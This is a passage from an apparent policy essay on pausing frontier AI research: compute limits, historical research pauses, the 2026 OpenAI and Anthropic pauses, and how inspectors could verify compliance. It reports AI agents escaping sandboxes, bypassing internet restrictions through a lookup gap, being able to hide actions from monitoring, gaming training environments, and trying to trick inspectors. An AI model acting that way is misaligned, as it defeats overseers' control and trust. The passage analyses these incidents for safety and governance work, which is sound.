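The list would be much shorter if it could omit everyone with only a few chips. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025), who also co-wrote the draft agreement, tested whether that would be safe. He identified 36 pretraining innovations that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 had used. For each one, he added up the compute for all the experiments in the original paper and noted how fast the hardware was.

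A rule limiting each developer to eight H100s would still have allowed about half of the innovations, as would a rule limiting total compute to what OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 language model. The inventors of the Transformer used one machine with eight older chips, which together were less than a tenth as fast as one H100. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

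However, the two rules would not have allowed the same half of the innovations. Nine took almost no FLOP, mostly because they do the same mathematics more efficiently and need only short tests, but some of those tests required a lot of hardware. Testing one method of spreading a model over many chips took the equivalent of about 480 H100s. By the figures in Barnett's catalogue, small groups limited to 10²¹ FLOP and eight H100s could have produced at most 12 of the 36 innovations.

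The inventors in Barnett's catalogue are also widely spread. Universities produced seven of the innovations, and five of these took less computing power than three H100s. Six innovations came entirely from outside the United States and China: three from Britain and one each from Germany, Canada and Singapore. The developers of both Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 used the German one, an optimiser called AdamW that came from a university. A list of only large American and Chinese companies would have left out that university.

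The study may make small groups look more productive than they are. Barnett counted only the experiments in the published papers, not the failures that came before them or the later tests that showed whether an idea worked at full scale. He also had no data on closed models and left out post-training. But the researchers were not trying to save compute, and many could probably have managed with less.

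The compute used to develop innovations has also grown about 2.5-fold each year, excluding those that needed almost none. If the trends continued, the median innovation of 2028 would take about 10²⁴ FLOP and 1,000 H100s. Leaving small groups off the list would then be much safer. But researchers may have used more compute simply because their employers had more, even if the innovations didn't need it.

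*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach and colleagues, gives a stronger reason to leave small groups out. It suggests that most of the progress in pretraining up to 2023 came from two innovations that become more valuable as training runs grow. These were the move from the LSTM to the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling, a better way of dividing compute between model size and training data. Together they account for 88% of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

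At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the assumed compute of a typical notable model in 2023, all the algorithmic improvements counted in one estimate reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 3,360. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the reduction over a decade may have been only 20-fold, less than the improvement in hardware over the same time. A small group with the newest algorithms would therefore gain far less from them than a frontier company. It might also fail to recognise a major discovery, because the benefit would look modest in small experiments. The figures for large runs are extrapolated from much smaller ones, so they could be far off.

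The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Barnett measures how much compute each innovation took to invent, and gives equal weight to one that saved 5% of the compute and one that saved 95%. Gundlach and colleagues measure how much developers gained from using the innovations. The Transformer fits both findings, because its inventors needed very little hardware but its advantage is greatest in huge training runs. The research behind Chinchilla scaling, by contrast, took about 10²³ FLOP, far more than a small group could afford.

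A small group that is still allowed to do research could invent a training method that only a large developer can fully exploit. If every large developer obeyed the compute limit, the method would do little harm until the pause ended. But a covert project with thousands of chips could use it as soon as the group published it. This is a reason to control the publication of new training methods, even if small groups may otherwise carry on as before.

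Past progress may also be a poor guide to what small groups would do under a pause. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that progress has favoured large training runs, but suggests this may be because developers were making their runs larger and looked for methods that suited larger runs. Barnett similarly expects researchers short of compute to turn to innovations that need less of it. If this is right, a compute limit would encourage the research that makes the limit easier to evade.

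DeepSeek is weak evidence that this has already happened, though some people cite it as proof. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours to train, while a Llama model with similar or worse performance took 30.8 million on better chips. It concludes that export controls cannot completely stop progress in the countries they affect. But two of the methods it credits, DeepSeek's version of mixture-of-experts and its multi-head latent attention, each took more than 10²³ FLOP to develop, by Barnett's estimates. DeepSeek's success is a good reason to put medium-sized companies on the list, but it shows little about what a laboratory with eight chips could do.

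### When the researcher is an AI system

All these headcounts depend on the assumption that people do the research. Scher thinks the number of people who need monitoring is limited only while humans remain the main source of progress. He expects that by the time an agreement took effect, AI systems would be doing a substantial share of AI research and development, and perhaps all of it.

By Anthropic's own count, Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's merged code by May 2026. That figure doesn't measure Claude's share of the research, since a person may have had the idea, planned the experiment and judged the result. For now, a list of Anthropic's researchers would include the people who direct the work, but it would be less and less useful for estimating how much work they can get done.

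A company could replace listed researchers with AI agents cheaply. At the $4 an hour that Chen and colleagues reported for their automated safety researchers, 5,000 agents working around the clock would cost about $175 million a year. They would not equal the 5,000 people at the top AI companies, because the agents Chen and colleagues tested ran short experiments on small models and had clear scores to improve. But a company could start them in a day, and an agency that monitored only hiring would not detect them.

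According to Epoch AI, OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and serving users in 2025. If a pause stopped the company's research but let it keep serving users, it would still have hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents that could also run research agents.

Open-weight models would make the problem worse. If a closed model became able to do useful AI research and the present lag continued, anyone could download a similar one within about four to seven months. Scher points out that AI systems are easy to copy and considerably harder to detect than human researchers, especially when the models are small enough to run on consumer hardware. A drafter could list the models that can do AI research and everyone with access to them, and Scher expects fewer legal and moral objections to closely monitoring AI systems than to closely monitoring people. But once such a model's parameters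 were public, the list of people with access would have no clear end.

A shortage of compute might make it easier to list who must stop. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only as long as developers have enough training compute to exploit them. In that case, automated researchers could discover a great deal during a pause without anyone being able to build a much stronger model, and a list of large chip owners would cover most of the danger. But if small experiments are enough to find and use the important improvements, that list would miss anyone who ran research agents on a few chips. According to Scher, the public evidence does not show how far compute limits frontier research, and earlier studies disagree.

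## How actual research pauses were defined and kept

Biologists paused some of their own experiments in the 1970s, the US government stopped funding others in 2014, and AI companies halted parts of their work in 2026. We can compare these cases by asking what stopped, what could continue, whom the pause bound, who checked compliance, and what ended it.

### The recombinant-DNA pause of 1974

In the early 1970s, biologists in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford joined DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria. Berg had planned to put this combined, or recombinant, DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, but he postponed that step after colleagues warned him that the bacteria might escape and carry tumour genes into people. In 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues found a simple way to multiply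 recombinant DNA by inserting it into plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria copy along with their own. Many laboratories could now put recombinant DNA into bacteria, the step Berg had postponed.

In July 1974 Berg and ten others, including Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, published a one-page letter called *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. They asked scientists throughout the world to join them in deferring two types of experiment:

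- making plasmids that might carry genes for antibiotic resistance or toxins into bacteria that lacked them, or that combined resistances in ways not found in nature;
- joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself, such as a plasmid.

A third kind of work, joining ordinary animal DNA to plasmids, could continue, but the letter asked researchers to weigh such plans carefully. Other molecular biology continued as before. In the terms used earlier for AI, the pause was defined mostly by activity. A biologist could usually tell whether an experiment was on the list by checking where the DNA came from and what the bacterium already carried, without having to predict how far the work would advance a field.

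The letter had no legal force. Its influence came from its signatories, who had invented much of the technique and were giving up experiments of their own. Cohen also had some practical control because many laboratories wanted his plasmid, and he asked them to promise not to make hazardous combinations with it. Berg later wrote that scientists observed the moratorium everywhere. Nobody inspected laboratories to confirm this, but it is plausible, because academic biologists get credit for an experiment by publishing it and would have gained little from a secret breach.

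Under the letter, the experiments could resume once either the hazards had been better evaluated or scientists had adequate methods to stop the new molecules from spreading. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met to discuss both conditions in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They had few new data on the hazards, which no one had measured, so they agreed on precautions instead. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside them. A few experiments remained off limits, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. The pause had lasted about seven months.

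The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which fund most American biomedical research, turned the conference's recommendations into detailed guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines applied to institutions that took NIH money but not to private companies, and each institution had its own committee to check compliance. This arrangement did not prevent a breach in 1977, when a team at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned the rat insulin gene with a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified. The researchers destroyed the clones and repeated the work with an approved plasmid. Most people learned of the breach from the magazine *Science*. NIH relaxed the guidelines step by step from the end of 1978, as experience suggested that the early fears had been exaggerated.

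### The funding pause on gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research gives organisms new or stronger abilities. It became controversial in 2011, when teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. In January 2012, flu researchers voluntarily paused such work for a planned 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. The White House decided to act in 2014, after US government laboratories mishandled live anthrax and found forgotten vials of smallpox.

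On 17 October 2014, the US government stopped new federal funding for projects that "may be reasonably anticipated" to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals, or more transmissible between them, by the respiratory route. It only encouraged researchers who already had federal money, or who got their money elsewhere, to stop. Work on natural viruses could continue unless the tests seemed likely to make the virus more harmful or transmissible. The head of a funding agency could also exempt research that was urgently necessary for public health or national security.

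The definition combined a list of three kinds of virus with a forecast of results. The list was easy to apply, but the forecast caused problems immediately. By NIH's count at the end of the pause, the definition had covered 21 projects, and NIH had let ten of them proceed, five on influenza and five on MERS. Ordinary mice do not catch MERS, so researchers who wanted to test vaccines and drugs had to adapt either the mice or the virus. Adapting the virus makes it more harmful to a mammal, which met the definition even if the virus became no more dangerous to people. The exceptions were needed partly because developing vaccines and drugs took the same steps as making a virus more dangerous.

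Ralph Baric's group at the University of North Carolina had begun another disputed study before the pause. The researchers put the surface protein of a bat coronavirus onto a SARS virus adapted to mice, to test whether the bat virus could infect people. NIH reviewed the study and let it continue. The group published it in 2015 and warned that reviewers might consider similar studies too risky in future, because nobody could rule out in advance that a combined virus would be more harmful.

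In 2016, NIH's infectious-disease institute tried to use a numerical limit instead of a forecast. EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit that passed federal money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology, planned to combine parts of bat coronaviruses. The NIH institute decided that the pause did not cover this work, but it required the researchers to stop and report if any combined virus grew more than ten times better than its parent. Some mice infected with a combined virus later became sicker than mice infected with the original. In 2021 NIH told Congress that EcoHealth had failed to report this immediately. EcoHealth disputed that it had broken the condition, saying that it had reported the data in 2018 and that NIH had not objected. The viruses were too different from the one that causes covid-19 to have been its source.

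The term "gain-of-function research" had more than one meaning. In 2024, Lawrence Tabak, NIH's principal deputy director, told a House subcommittee that NIH had funded such research in Wuhan in the generic sense, but not in the sense used in the regulations.

An expert board advised the government during the pause, using a risk assessment of about a thousand pages. In May 2016 the board concluded that only a small subset of gain-of-function research needed extra oversight. The pause ended on 19 December 2017, more than three years after it began, when the health department adopted a review procedure for work on enhanced pathogens that could cause a pandemic. The new rule still depended on what people could "reasonably anticipate". In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised the department for giving no standard for interpreting those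 words.

### The definition returns in 2025

President Trump's executive order of 5 May 2025 suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until a new policy was ready. The order applies to every infectious agent and toxin, whereas the 2014 pause covered only three kinds of virus. Research falls under the order if it could have "significant societal consequences" and seeks or achieves at least one of seven outcomes, such as making an agent more transmissible, helping it resist treatment or changing which species it can infect.

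The words "seek or achieve" define restricted research by its purpose or its result. This covers researchers who enhance a pathogen by accident, but it also means that a project can become restricted halfway through. The seven outcomes are fairly concrete, so most of the uncertainty lies in "significant societal consequences", which the order does not define. Suppose a laboratory exposes tuberculosis bacteria to an antibiotic to learn which mutations let them survive. The experiment produces resistant bacteria, and tuberculosis kills over a million people a year. But doctors already see such resistance in patients, and finding the mutations helps them choose the right drug, so two careful officials could classify the project differently.

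NIH began by asking the institutions it funds to identify their own dangerous projects. In July 2025, *Nature* reported that the agency had flagged more than 40 for possible suspension. Officials missed the order's 120-day deadline for writing the replacement policy. The government's list of outcomes was longer than it had been in the first funding pause eleven years earlier, but the threshold for how serious an outcome had to be still depended on an undefined adjective.

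### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped in the summer of 2026

The AI pauses of 2026 began with accidents. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, during a test of their hacking skills and broke into parts of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. OpenAI immediately stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. Staff then reviewed each project before letting it resume, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

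For two weeks, OpenAI also halted reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards successful attempts at a task, but only for its latest models "intended for deployment". Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. Smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and work on products for customers continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

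Much of the work on Astra, OpenAI's next model, had to wait until engineers had moved it to more secure computers. OpenAI gave safety and alignment projects priority but did not exempt them. This made sense because OpenAI feared that a capable model with tools might break out, and a model in an alignment experiment can do so as easily as one in a commercial training run. A pause meant to give alignment research time to catch up would need to exempt that research.

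OpenAI voluntarily told the White House that it would delay Astra, an official confirmed in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The public heard about the two-week pause on 18 August, when OpenAI was already describing it in the past tense, so outsiders could not check it while it lasted. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after meeting new security requirements of its own, but kept some smaller experimental runs on hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which announced the restart four days later, also concluded that Astra had reached the company's highest level of cyber risk and that its safeguards were good enough for release.

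Even OpenAI's descriptions of the pause differ slightly. The company described it in August as applying to its latest models intended for deployment, and in September as applying to "certain frontier training (including certain training for Astra)". It called the large run "planned" in August and "restarted" in September, so it is unclear whether the run had begun before the pause. These differences matter little for a voluntary pause, but a rival that had promised to match it would have wanted to know what had stopped and when.

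Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. The company stopped outside organisations from running cyber evaluations on unreleased models, and briefly stopped its own. It also paused the riskier training environments for several weeks, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains. During that time, engineers built a program to detect and block escape attempts. By 31 August the evaluations and most of the reinforcement learning were running again, but some high-risk environments were still paused pending a manual review or a better version of the program.

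This pause was hard to see from outside. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that its guardrails prevented behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused part of its own training. The two statements are compatible, since Anthropic stopped particular environments, while OpenAI stopped a whole stage of training for some models. But a reader on 19 August could easily have concluded that only OpenAI had stopped anything.

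Anthropic had tried a stricter procedure in April, before the incidents. It froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month because it was creating environments faster than it could check them. Staff flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults, such as tasks that a model could pass by cheating, and reinstated them only after repairs. Each repaired environment needed a new certificate before it could be used in another training run. The pause applied to a list of files that the company already had, so there was little room to dispute what it covered. Even so, some human reviewers wrongly dismissed the automatic warnings, and faulty environments stayed in use.

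### The pauses of September and November

On 20 September an OpenAI agent got around the internet restrictions in a training run. It was supposed to research a question using a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it found a gap in the system that looks up internet addresses and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. The run should have stopped automatically but did not, and staff were unsure whether it should be stopped. Someone ended it manually about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

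OpenAI permanently stopped the affected run and then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. This was the widest of the company pauses and had the clearest condition for ending. Work would resume after OpenAI itself had confirmed that the gap was closed and had made further attempts to break its own defences.

OpenAI acknowledged in a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* that teams of AI agents had found ways to escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. The company paused reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models, then resumed both on 1 October after engineers fixed the flaws. The word "internal" suggests that the pause never applied to customers. OpenAI counts the 11 days from the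 incident, although it stopped only one run at first and decided on the wider pause afterwards.

OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. The day before, METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies AI risk, had published a separate review from earlier in the year. They had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told them that it had repaired everything affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. Neither nonprofit certified that OpenAI had kept the September pause or that it was safe to end it.

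The company has since tried to make such decisions more systematic. While the September pause was still in force, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a process in which a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and from there to the public. An internal advisory group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. The committee is more independent than the research managers, but it is still part of the organisation whose work it would stop.

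Anthropic delayed pretraining from November until at least January. Amodei wrote that the company wanted to improve its security and alignment first; the delay was not a response to an accident. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduced the passage and called the delay a pause. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) used the more cautious word "delayed". An inspector can see that a running computation has stopped, but can recognise a delay only by knowing when the computation would otherwise have started, and only Anthropic knows its original schedule.

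Smaller research projects continue during the delay and will make up for some of the lost time, as Amodei acknowledged in a note quoted in UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees are following. If Amodei is not satisfied with the progress by January, the company will extend the delay, but he has not published a standard others could use to judge whether it should.

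Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help build later ones, far less than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the shorter period to competition and investor pressure, and notes that the company may lengthen it. METR agreed in October to evaluate Anthropic's models and safety practices, which could eventually let outsiders check such promises.

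### From colleagues and single companies to rival states

Each of these pauses covered a limited activity rather than a whole field. The biologists of 1974 gave up two types of experiment. The 2014 funding pause affected 21 projects, whereas Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people do research relevant to frontier AI. Even OpenAI's broad measure in September affected only its most capable models, for less than two weeks. These cases therefore support pausing a few named activities much more than pausing AI research in general.

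Vague wording did less harm where the people who wrote the rule also applied it. An OpenAI researcher who wondered whether a project involved "tool-use (defined broadly)" could ask the managers who had chosen the phrase, and they could stop the project even if the phrase didn't cover it. The American government and the scientists it funded worked less closely together, and they argued for years over what "reasonably anticipated" meant. Two governments that distrust each other would have even less reason to accept each other's interpretation of a rule.

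The biologists also had unusual advantages. In 1974 their field was still small enough that its leaders knew one another, and they published in the same journals. They lost some months of work but no customers or military advantage. However, they could promise only to limit their own experiments and could not speak for what their governments did in secret. The organisers of Asilomar left biological weapons off the agenda, and Soviet scientists attended the conference while their government was building Biopreparat, a secret organisation that used genetic engineering to develop biological weapons.

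A company can enforce a pause on itself more easily than rival states can enforce one on each other, because its managers can see every computer it runs and order staff to switch them off. It may also want the pause for its own sake. A model that escapes during training can damage the company's systems and reputation, so OpenAI had good reason to repair its defences whether or not Anthropic did the same. Once the repairs are finished, the company no longer has that reason to pause. If it stayed paused to give society time to adapt, it would lose its lead as rivals caught up, and none of the 2026 pauses tested whether a company would accept that for long.

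OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped large parts of their training at short notice, sorted the work by risk and restarted it in stages. Their pauses show that a frontier developer can carry out an order to pause without shutting down its products or dismissing its staff. But the public may be unable to check whether a developer has obeyed, since in every case in the table that involved a company, people had only the company's word for what had stopped.

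| Pause | What stopped | What could continue | Whom it bound | Who checked | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–1975 | Two types of experiment | All other molecular biology | Nobody by law; scientists by appeal | Nobody formally; colleagues and journals | Agreement on precautions at Asilomar |
| Gain-of-function funding, 2014–2017 | New federal money for enhancing three kinds of virus | Work on natural viruses; ten excepted projects | Applicants for US federal funding | The funding agencies | A new federal review procedure |
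| Gain-of-function order, from May 2025 | Federal funding for "dangerous" enhancement of any agent or toxin | Work without "significant societal consequences" | Recipients of US federal funding | Funded institutions first, then NIH | Due to end with a new policy, which missed its deadline |
| OpenAI, July–August 2026 | Reinforcement learning on the latest models for two weeks; the largest run until 28 August | Smaller runs, other research, products | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI's own security requirements |
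| Anthropic, summer 2026 | External cyber evaluations; riskier training environments | Other training and products | Anthropic and its outside testers | Anthropic | New safeguards, with some environments still paused on 31 August |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | Apparently, use by customers | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI's repairs and tests, on 1 October |
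| Anthropic, from November 2026 | The start of pretraining for the next model | Smaller internal research | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic's decision, in January at the earliest |

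## Checking that the research has stopped

The company pauses of 2026 rested on each company's word, which a rival state would hardly accept, so outsiders would have to check. In 2023, Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* argued that the US government lacked the staff and technical means to verify a national moratorium and would have to ask companies and universities to certify their own compliance. Unless a whistleblower came forward, violations would be "nearly impossible to detect". Nuclear inspectors have an easier job because uranium and centrifuges are hard to obtain and have few uses, whereas data and computing power are readily available and most of their uses would stay legal.

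The computing power needed for frontier models is scarce. A large training run takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, which cost about $30,000 each and which only a few firms can make. Buying them also leaves a paper trail. William Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, points out in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that a business that buys $10 million worth of computers will tell the tax authorities, because it would otherwise lose a large deduction.

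AI chips have many lawful uses, as Brookings pointed out. Companies can use the same chips to train a model or to answer customers' questions, so inspectors who have found the chips still need to know what they are being used for. Chips also keep no trace of last month's calculations, whereas a nuclear inspector can wipe a surface and find particles of enriched uranium years after someone worked there.

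### Finding the chips and keeping track of them

Scher and colleagues propose that the parties check a compute limit by finding existing AI chips, tracking new ones from the factory, gathering all the chips in monitored data centres and making sure that nobody uses them for forbidden training.

Most existing chips would enter the system when their owners declared them at the start of the agreement. Intelligence agencies and police would look for the rest in sales records, electricity use, satellite images and tips from insiders. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has already used public evidence to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed about 1.1 million of the others to China and 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners.

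Knowing who owns the chips is not enough to locate them, and Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres accounts for only 15% of them. Governments could find more using customs records and spies, but missing even a tiny share could leave enough chips to violate the draft agreement. A thousand H100s, only 0.03% of those 3.4 million, could exceed its limit in about a month.

Analysts recognise a data centre in satellite images mainly by its cooling equipment. They can reliably find sites that draw more than 10 megawatts, roughly what 10,000 H100s need, but may miss smaller ones. A site with a thousand chips would draw about one megawatt, less than many ordinary factories use.

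New chips are easier to track. TSMC makes the processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory. Only three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use. Inspectors could register each chip at the factory and follow it through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre. If they lost track of a factory's output, the parties could halt its production. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that this would work today, because a secret factory for frontier chips would be too large and complicated to build.

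Inspectors at the monitored sites would at first have continuous physical access to the chips, and tamper-proof cameras could help them monitor the chips. As a last resort, someone could cut the power to the whole site from a single point. Koopmanschap and Barten think these measures would be enough to stop violations at the sites they cover. But they assess only technical feasibility, leaving out legal, commercial and sovereignty objections, and they don't consider consumer graphics cards, which can run small experiments.

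### Telling training from inference

If a pause allows people to keep using existing models, the chips have to keep running. Inspectors then need to distinguish inference from training, ideally without reading customers' messages or seeing the company's model parameters.

Training a large model and running it for customers, which is called inference, usually look different from outside. During training, thousands of chips work on the same parameters and have to exchange their proposed adjustments after each batch of text before they can continue. Heavy traffic therefore crosses the network in a regular rhythm, and power consumption tends to rise and fall with it. During inference, small groups of chips handle separate requests, and little data passes between the groups. Inspectors could measure the power and traffic with their own devices. Several proposals would also limit the speed of the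 connections between groups of chips, which would hamper large training runs but affect inference much less.

Inspectors could also check the company's own account of what its chips did. The company would log every job, and the inspectors would rerun a random sample on hardware they trust and compare the results, allowing for small differences because chips can round numbers slightly differently each time. If 1% of the logged jobs were forbidden training under a false description, rerunning 300 random jobs would catch at least one with a probability of 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. This assumes that the log is complete. Power measurements help test this, because a chip that used far more electricity than its declared jobs require must have done something else.

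The distinction between training and inference is becoming less clear. Reinforcement learning mixes the two, because the model's attempts at a task are inference and only the adjustments that follow are training. Ansari examines conditions under which the distinction would disappear.

Article VII of the draft agreement requires owners to switch off any chips that inspectors cannot check with confidence, and inspectors keep verifying that the chips stay off. This is reliable but expensive, because the owners lose everything the chips would have earned.

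*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification that work largely independently of each other. One uses security features built into the chips. Two use separate devices attached to the chips, which can measure network traffic and power, among other things. The other three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes and interviews. If each layer independently had a 50% chance of missing a violation, all six would miss it one time in 64. But the first three layers work only on chips that inspectors know about, so all three would miss a secret data centre. At the same odds, the three layers that rely on people would all miss it one time in eight.

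The layers that rely on people could start now, but much of the hardware is unfinished. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes checks on the location, buyer and use of exported chips. These checks would take about a year to introduce, and the US government, exporters or accredited auditors could carry them out. They would help against ordinary smugglers, but a state that controls its own data centres has far more opportunity to tamper with the chips.

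*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) notes that most mechanisms for enforcing rules on the chip are still policy proposals, without a design that engineers could build. The crudest mechanism, a kill switch for the whole chip, would also interrupt harmless work on the same system. Barnett wants governments to fund chip monitoring that could withstand attacks by states. Prototypes and demonstrations do not yet provide that level of security.

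People who want the two superpowers to stop disagree about how well anyone could verify that they had. Jeremie Harris, who co-wrote a 2024 assessment of AI risk for the US government, says in Shapira's *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* (2026) that the technology to verify confidently that China has stopped does not exist today. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes a simpler method, in which inspectors work inside AI companies and data centres, question the staff and examine the hardware. It compares hiding an unapproved training run from them to taking off without air-traffic control noticing. This is persuasive for large runs at known sites, but Harris's doubt applies most strongly to sites that China has not declared.

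### Research that needs few chips

Many useful experiments need only a handful of chips, so inspectors enforcing a research ban have to watch people, code and documents as well as chips. Scher catalogued 28 ways to do this and considered three kinds of violator. The first is a government running a secret project with good security and possibly hidden data centres. The second is an established developer such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, which has great expertise but is known to inspectors and generally obeys the law. The third is a rogue academic or small group with few resources.

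| What the mechanisms target | Number | Examples | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowing, intelligence gathering, interviews, searches | A small project with loyal staff |
| Declared high-risk organisations | 12 | Code review, resident auditors, registration of research plans | Groups that never declared themselves |
| Declared chips | 5 | Review of training for new methods, monitoring of inference | Chips that nobody has found |
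| Spread of models, algorithms and data | 3 | Keeping models that can do AI research from being built or copied | Anything that has already leaked |

Scher acknowledges that five of the 28 are not verification in the usual sense. Training courses for researchers, for example, don't detect violations, but they make accidental ones less likely and teach people where to report others.

Most researchers would probably obey the law without close surveillance. Scher guesses that total effort would fall to 1% to 10% of its earlier level once the research became illegal, though he calls the figure speculative. With 30,000 people in the field today, that would leave the equivalent of 300 to 3,000 people working. A few hundred isolated hobbyists would matter far less than the same number of experts in one secret government laboratory.

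Whistleblowers are among the best ways to find such a laboratory. Scher suggests a programme modelled on that of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher also suggests anonymous reporting channels and asylum for informants and their families. But people can report a project only if they know what it is for, and a government can divide the work so that most participants see nothing suspicious. It can also replace much of the staff with AI agents, which would leave fewer people who could report the project.

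Inspectors could also interview researchers and officials, as they may under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but people lie. Scher would sponsor research into lie detection, although scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening. Even a fairly good test would flag mostly innocent people if violators were rare. Suppose 100 of 30,000 researchers are breaking the rules, and a test catches 80% of liars but wrongly flags 10% of honest people. It would flag 80 violators and 2,990 innocent researchers, so fewer than 3% of the people it flagged would be guilty. A positive result could justify a further look at someone's work, but not a penalty.

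Intelligence agencies can narrow the search for banned research by watching who hires experts or rents chips. They would have fewer physical signs to look for than with a nuclear programme, because the only notable ones in AI research are chips and data centres.

If intelligence points to a particular building, inspectors need to get in before anyone can remove the evidence. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member state at short notice, and that state has no right to refuse. No member has ever used this power. Article X of the draft agreement also provides for challenge inspections. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve searches of property, files and computers.

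The Chemical Weapons Convention is a poor model for AI inspections in one respect. It lets an inspected state cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers to protect unrelated secrets. Inspectors looking for nerve agent can still take samples, but the evidence of forbidden AI research is mostly on the computers, so an AI agreement would have to give inspectors access to them.

Established developers are easier to monitor because inspectors know where they are. Scher proposes that an AI system screen all their code, experiment logs and research documents. It would report only possible violations, so human inspectors would not need to see trade secrets. But the inspectors would have to make sure that no code bypassed the screening, and that nobody could turn the AI against the inspectors or trick it, as some agents in the study by Chen and colleagues tried to do. An AI that can recognise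 an important new training method may also be able to invent one. The inspectors would then depend on a system that the pause is meant to restrict.

Human auditors could work alongside the software. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Auditors of AI research would have a harder task, because a researcher can think through a forbidden idea in the office and test it elsewhere.

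Developers would also register their research plans before starting. This would mainly prevent accidental violations, but it would also remove excuses, since any forbidden work discovered later would mean that either the agency had wrongly approved the plan or the researchers had evaded the process. Registration would not stop people who are prepared to evade it, and the agency would still have to guess where honest projects might lead.

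Inspectors could detect covert research by checking large training runs for new methods. A covert group might discover a better algorithm on a few hidden chips, but it would need thousands more to get the full benefit. If inspectors monitor all the large clusters, they can read the code for each training run and check that every method in it was either known before the pause or irrelevant to frontier AI. They would still miss a discovery used in a secret data centre. They would also need a record of the methods known when the pause began, including companies' unpublished ones. Otherwise, a company could present a new method as an old trade secret.

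Inspectors could similarly scan the prompts and responses of AI models for signs of forbidden research. But users can disguise the work, as people already do to get around chatbots' safeguards. Because running a model takes so few chips, scanning would give much confidence only if it covered almost every cluster that could run a capable one.

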